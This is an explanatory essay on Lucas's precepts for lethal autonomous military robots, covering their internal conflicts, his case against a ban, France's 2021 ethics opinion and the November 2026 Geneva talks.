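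Precepts 5 and 6 can conflict. Suppose the armed boat passes its trials, keeps sailors out of danger and breaks the rules less often than crews do. Precept 5 then morally requires the navy to use it, but Precept 6 forbids the navy to let the boat decide alone whether to attack. Usually the navy can satisfy both by giving the boat a supervisor. But the trials might show that the boat does better without one, perhaps because supervisors under pressure overrule correct decisions. Precept 4, which requires a force to use whichever means complies best with the law, would then favour operating the boat unsupervised. Lucas doesn't say which precept should take priority.

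Sparrow thought it would be impossible to keep a person in the loop in long-range anti-submarine warfare and stealthy air strikes. The armed forces gave assurances that there would always be one, but he called this a "politically expedient fiction". This is awkward for Lucas, who expected some of the most promising military robots to work at sea, including against submarines.

The effect of Precept 6 depends on what counts as oversight, which Lucas doesn't define. Marchant and colleagues list weapons already in service for which a person is in charge but does not directly supervise the use of force, including the Phalanx and CAPTOR, a sea mine that can launch a torpedo at a submarine by itself. If laying the mine counts as oversight, Precept 6 will forbid very little and hardly ever conflict with Precept 5. If someone must be able to stop each attack, Precept 6 is a serious restriction, and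 passing the Arkin test is no longer enough for a machine to replace people. The stricter reading fits better with Lucas's concern for accountability, since a person who could have stopped an attack bears more responsibility for it than one who laid a mine months earlier.

Lucas may have added the oversight rule late. Precept 8 refers to due care "as defined in Precept 6", but due care is Precept 7. Precept 7 itself requires designers to comply only with Precepts 1 to 5. Both references would make sense in a draft without the oversight rule, where due care would have been Precept 6 and covered all the precepts before it. The footnote crediting Asaro also gives his first name as Robert instead of Peter, which may be a sign of haste. None of this is proof, and other cross-references in the article are correct. Lucas published a version of the article in the *Amsterdam Law Forum* in December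 2014, and comparing the two texts might show whether he added the rule late.

Precept 7 refers only to "Precepts 1–5", so read literally, it would let a manufacturer build a boat that no supervisor could stop and still claim to have taken due care. Lucas presumably didn't intend that, and he could have prevented it by writing "Precepts 1–6".

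## How does the chapter fit with Lucas's other writing and his case against a ban?

Lucas wrote about military robots almost every year from 2010 to 2014 and reused many of his ideas. He began with "Postmodern War" (2010), a ten-page piece that opened a special issue of the *Journal of Military Ethics*. He later drew on other papers in that issue. The Arkin test takes its name from Arkin's paper, and Lucas cites a paper by the philosopher Bradley Strawser for Precept 2, on sparing a force's own people unnecessary risk. Strawser argued that armed forces have a duty to use remotely piloted aircraft if doing so protects the crew and the aircraft do the job equally well.

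In his footnote on the Arkin test, Lucas refers readers to his *Industrial Challenges of Military Robotics* (2011), so he had probably worked out the test two years before he published the precepts. He cites "Engineering, Ethics, and Industry", his contribution to a 2013 collection that Strawser edited, for his view that armed forces need safe, law-abiding machines and not artificial consciences.

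The list of eleven precepts was new in 2013, but Lucas had already tried the method on cyber conflict. He had gone through the literature and listed the conditions on which people seemed to agree. For example, a state should use a cyber weapon only for a compelling reason, after every reasonable alternative has failed, and only against military targets. He then applied the robot precepts to cyber war. If a cyber attack would achieve the same result as a bomb with less destruction, Precept 4 makes the cyber attack obligatory.

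In *Automated Warfare* (2014), Lucas extended the discussion to border surveillance, drug interdiction and police work. He also complained that the debate's focus on armed aircraft and targeted killing obscured the more easily justified uses of robots on the ground and at sea. In a September 2013 talk, according to the Markkula Center, he had discussed a robotic submarine that meets warships that might attack it. This case is harder than the marine sanctuary in *Automated Warfare*, because a chart can show the sanctuary's boundary but not whether a warship is about to fire. Lucas gave the same answer in both cases, that the robot should seek authorisation as a human commander would.

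*Robots on the Battlefield* came out in January 2014, after the list of precepts and probably just before *Automated Warfare*. But Lucas may have written the chapter earlier, since Doaré and colleagues took some of their chapters from older books. A chapter written in 2011 could include the Arkin test but probably not the eleven precepts, while one from late 2013 would very likely mention them. Until someone compares the chapter with the articles, it isn't safe to credit it with ideas known only from them.

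### Did Lucas change his mind?

Lucas seems to have changed his mind in two places, though neither case is clear. One is his harder line on Sparrow's responsibility gap after 2011. But he wrote the 2011 article with ten others, including a retired brigadier general, a Navy lawyer and Arkin. In it, Marchant and colleagues said they wanted to raise awareness of the issues rather than defend a view. Lucas may have thought the objection weak all along and left that opinion out of a joint paper.

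Lucas also seems to have said different things about moral robots in the same year. In the article he wrote that nobody needs unmanned systems to be more humane than people. The Markkula Center reports him as saying that robots with sophisticated enough rules might be more moral in war than humans, because they are never angry or racist. The two statements are compatible if "moral" means following the rules. The wording may also be the summariser's rather than Lucas's.

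Lucas's later books mostly continue his earlier views. Demy, Lucas and Strawser's *Military Ethics and Emerging Technologies* reprints Arkin's case for robots alongside Sharkey's "Saying 'No!'" and another reply to Arkin by Ryan Tonkens. Lucas thought the critics worth reading, but their inclusion doesn't show that he had come to agree with them. His 2023 book starts, as his 2013 article did, from the proverb that law and morality lag behind technology. He concludes that people should reason by analogy from the rules they already have and write down what they agree on, though the proverb could also support a ban, since lawmakers who are always late might do well to act early.

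### Where the idea of soft law came from

Lucas credits this approach to the 2011 article. Marchant and colleagues belonged to a consortium of institutions studying new military technologies, and they wanted a national and international discussion before anyone deployed lethal autonomous robots. They reviewed several ways to govern these robots: changes to national policy, the law of war and rules of engagement, as well as treaties and soft law such as codes of conduct.

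In Lucas's account of soft law, the people who build and use a technology examine their own work, ask where the limits of acceptable conduct seem to be, and write those limits down as best practice. A laboratory could adopt such a code within months and revise it when the technology changed, without waiting for governments to negotiate and ratify a treaty. Lucas offered his precepts as a draft of this kind and invited readers to say whether he had stated them correctly, how widely people held them and what was missing.

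In the 2011 article, soft law is one option among several, but Lucas made it the alternative to a ban. He wrote of unenforceable treaties and "futile hand-wringing" about morality. He was also confident that the two sides already agreed on more than they realised. That is plausible for the rule against falsifying safety tests, but much less plausible for his claim that using a robot can be morally required, which the campaigners for a ban didn't accept.

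### The case for a ban, and Lucas's reply

Human Rights Watch made the best-known case for a ban in *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a treaty against developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons. Its objections about the law of war, compassion and accountability were largely those that Sparrow, Sharkey and Asaro had already raised. All three were leading figures in the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which also wanted a ban before anyone built such weapons. An early ban has a practical advantage because governments find it easier to give up a weapon they don't yet have.

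Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, proposed in January 2013 that governments should class these weapons as *mala in se*, or evil in themselves, a category that includes rape and biological weapons. He argued, among other things, that the machines' actions would be unpredictable and that nobody could fully control them. Lucas saw that this would defeat his starting point, since Precept 1 makes an exception for means that are evil in themselves. He replied that the comparison with rape and biological weapons was not obvious, and that Wallach relied on the discredited claim about accountability. Neither reply addresses unpredictability, which also worried Lucas when he discussed strong artificial intelligence.

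Lucas and Wallach were closer than this exchange suggests. According to *Automated Warfare*, Wallach's proposal covered weapons that could make targeting decisions without any human oversight, which Precept 6 already rules out. They disagreed mainly about whether the prohibition should be binding and whether it should cover developing the weapons as well as using them.

Lucas called proposals for a ban "premature, ill timed, and ill informed". He thought Human Rights Watch was well-intentioned but often wrong about technical details, and he expected its treaty to hold back useful machines, such as autonomous robots for natural disasters. Whether it would do so depends on the treaty's wording. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids using chlorine to kill people but lets waterworks buy it, because it defines a chemical weapon partly by its purpose. A treaty on weapons that select and attack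 people could likewise allow robots that search rubble. Lucas's objection is stronger where the same research serves both purposes, since software that finds a survivor under a collapsed building could also help to find an enemy soldier.

Lucas's strongest objection to a ban is that many of the relevant states would refuse it and nobody could enforce it against them, so attempting one would weaken respect for international law. He could have added that autonomy is unusually hard to inspect. An inspector can count missiles, but two drones that look identical may differ only in whether the software waits for a person's order, and their owner can change that overnight.

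However, a government that ignores a treaty is unlikely to feel bound by a code of practice, so soft law has the same weakness. A ban can also be worth having even if it doesn't bind everyone. Marchant and colleagues mention in a footnote that the Ottawa Treaty of 1997 banned anti-personnel mines although the United States, China, Russia and 34 other countries remained outside it. Its members then destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines. In 2025, with Russia at war in Ukraine, five members that border Russia announced they were leaving. This history gives some support to both sides. The treaty changed what many armies did even without the great powers, but some members gave it up once they felt threatened.

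### France's answer in 2021

France, whose military academy had co-published *Robots on the Battlefield*, later adopted a position that rejects some autonomous weapons and sets conditions on others. In January 2020 the armed forces minister asked the Defense Ethics Committee, a standing body, for advice. In its *Opinion on the Integration of Autonomy into Lethal Weapon Systems* (2021), the committee distinguished two kinds of weapon. It reserved the term "lethal autonomous weapon systems" for weapons that can change their own rules of operation and so depart from the limits people set for them, and said France should not use, make or export these. It said that "partially autonomous" weapons, which can identify and attack targets but only within limits of space, time and target that commanders have set, could be acceptable under strict conditions.

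Much of this resembles Lucas's thinking. The committee emphasised that every autonomous system runs on software whose rules are written by people. Its 25 guidelines call for testing throughout a weapon's life, a formal record of who is responsible for what, and training for everyone from operators to engineers and diplomats. One guideline forbids a partially autonomous weapon from leaving its assigned limits unless the chain of command intervenes, and Lucas's underwater vehicle follows the same rule at the edge of the sanctuary.

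The Defense Ethics Committee disagreed with Lucas about fully autonomous weapons, which it rejected. It doubted that they would comply with the law, and it also objected that they would break the chain of command and offend the honour and dignity of French soldiers. Passing the Arkin test would answer only the doubt about compliance.

The French refusal did not cover the weapons that most worried campaigners. In *A French Opinion on the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*, Jeangène Vilmer (2021) considered the complaint that his committee had rejected something nobody wanted while making the realistic weapons respectable. He called the concern legitimate but denied that this was the intention. He said a weapon that set its own rules would be too unpredictable to be militarily useful. He listed the Israeli Harop and the Turkish Kargu-2, which can circle over an area before diving at a target, among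 existing weapons that might count as partially autonomous.

The opinion still gives some support to Lucas's claim that agreed principles can arrive before a treaty. So do the eleven guiding principles that governments in the UN talks on autonomous weapons had endorsed by 2019, which the committee reprinted as an appendix. Under one of them, people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. Under another, new policies should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology, a concern Lucas had about disaster robots. There is no sign that he influenced either text. Jeangène Vilmer thought clear national policies would make it easier to agree on global rules, but many governments wanted to go further than soft law.

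### Geneva, November 2026

On 21 November 2026, after a week of talks in Geneva, governments agreed to start drafting international rules on lethal autonomous weapons. They have two years to draft them and have not decided whether the rules will be binding. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report, says around 100 countries favoured binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules.

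Lucas was right that a ban would be unacceptable to important military powers. But he had also written that proposals for a ban did not reflect the concerns of most stakeholders. If the stakeholders are governments, this now looks wrong, since The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) reported that most of the 128 participating states wanted binding law. He may have been thinking of engineers and armed forces, but he cited no survey of them.

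The weak result is also partly due to procedure. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains that the forum decides by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations on firmer rules, but their proposal failed. Supporters of the mine ban faced the same obstacle in the 1990s and negotiated their treaty outside this forum. Willing states could do so again, though without the countries that make most of the weapons.

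Lucas's complaint that a ban was premature has held up least well. When he made it, he told his audience that lethal autonomous robots did not exist. According to ABC News, activists were saying by the time of the Geneva meeting that drones able to strike on their own had already been used in war, though not widely. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that weapons using AI to choose targets could be unreliable in unfamiliar surroundings, cause unexpected escalation and erode human oversight. The paper shares Lucas's concern for useful research, but its remedy is regulation drafted with technical knowledge.

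There is still no ban, so we can't yet tell from the Geneva talks whether one could be enforced or would hold back disaster robots. If the drafters settle for a nonbinding text, the result will be close to what Lucas asked for in 2013, though he expected engineers and armed forces to write much of it themselves.
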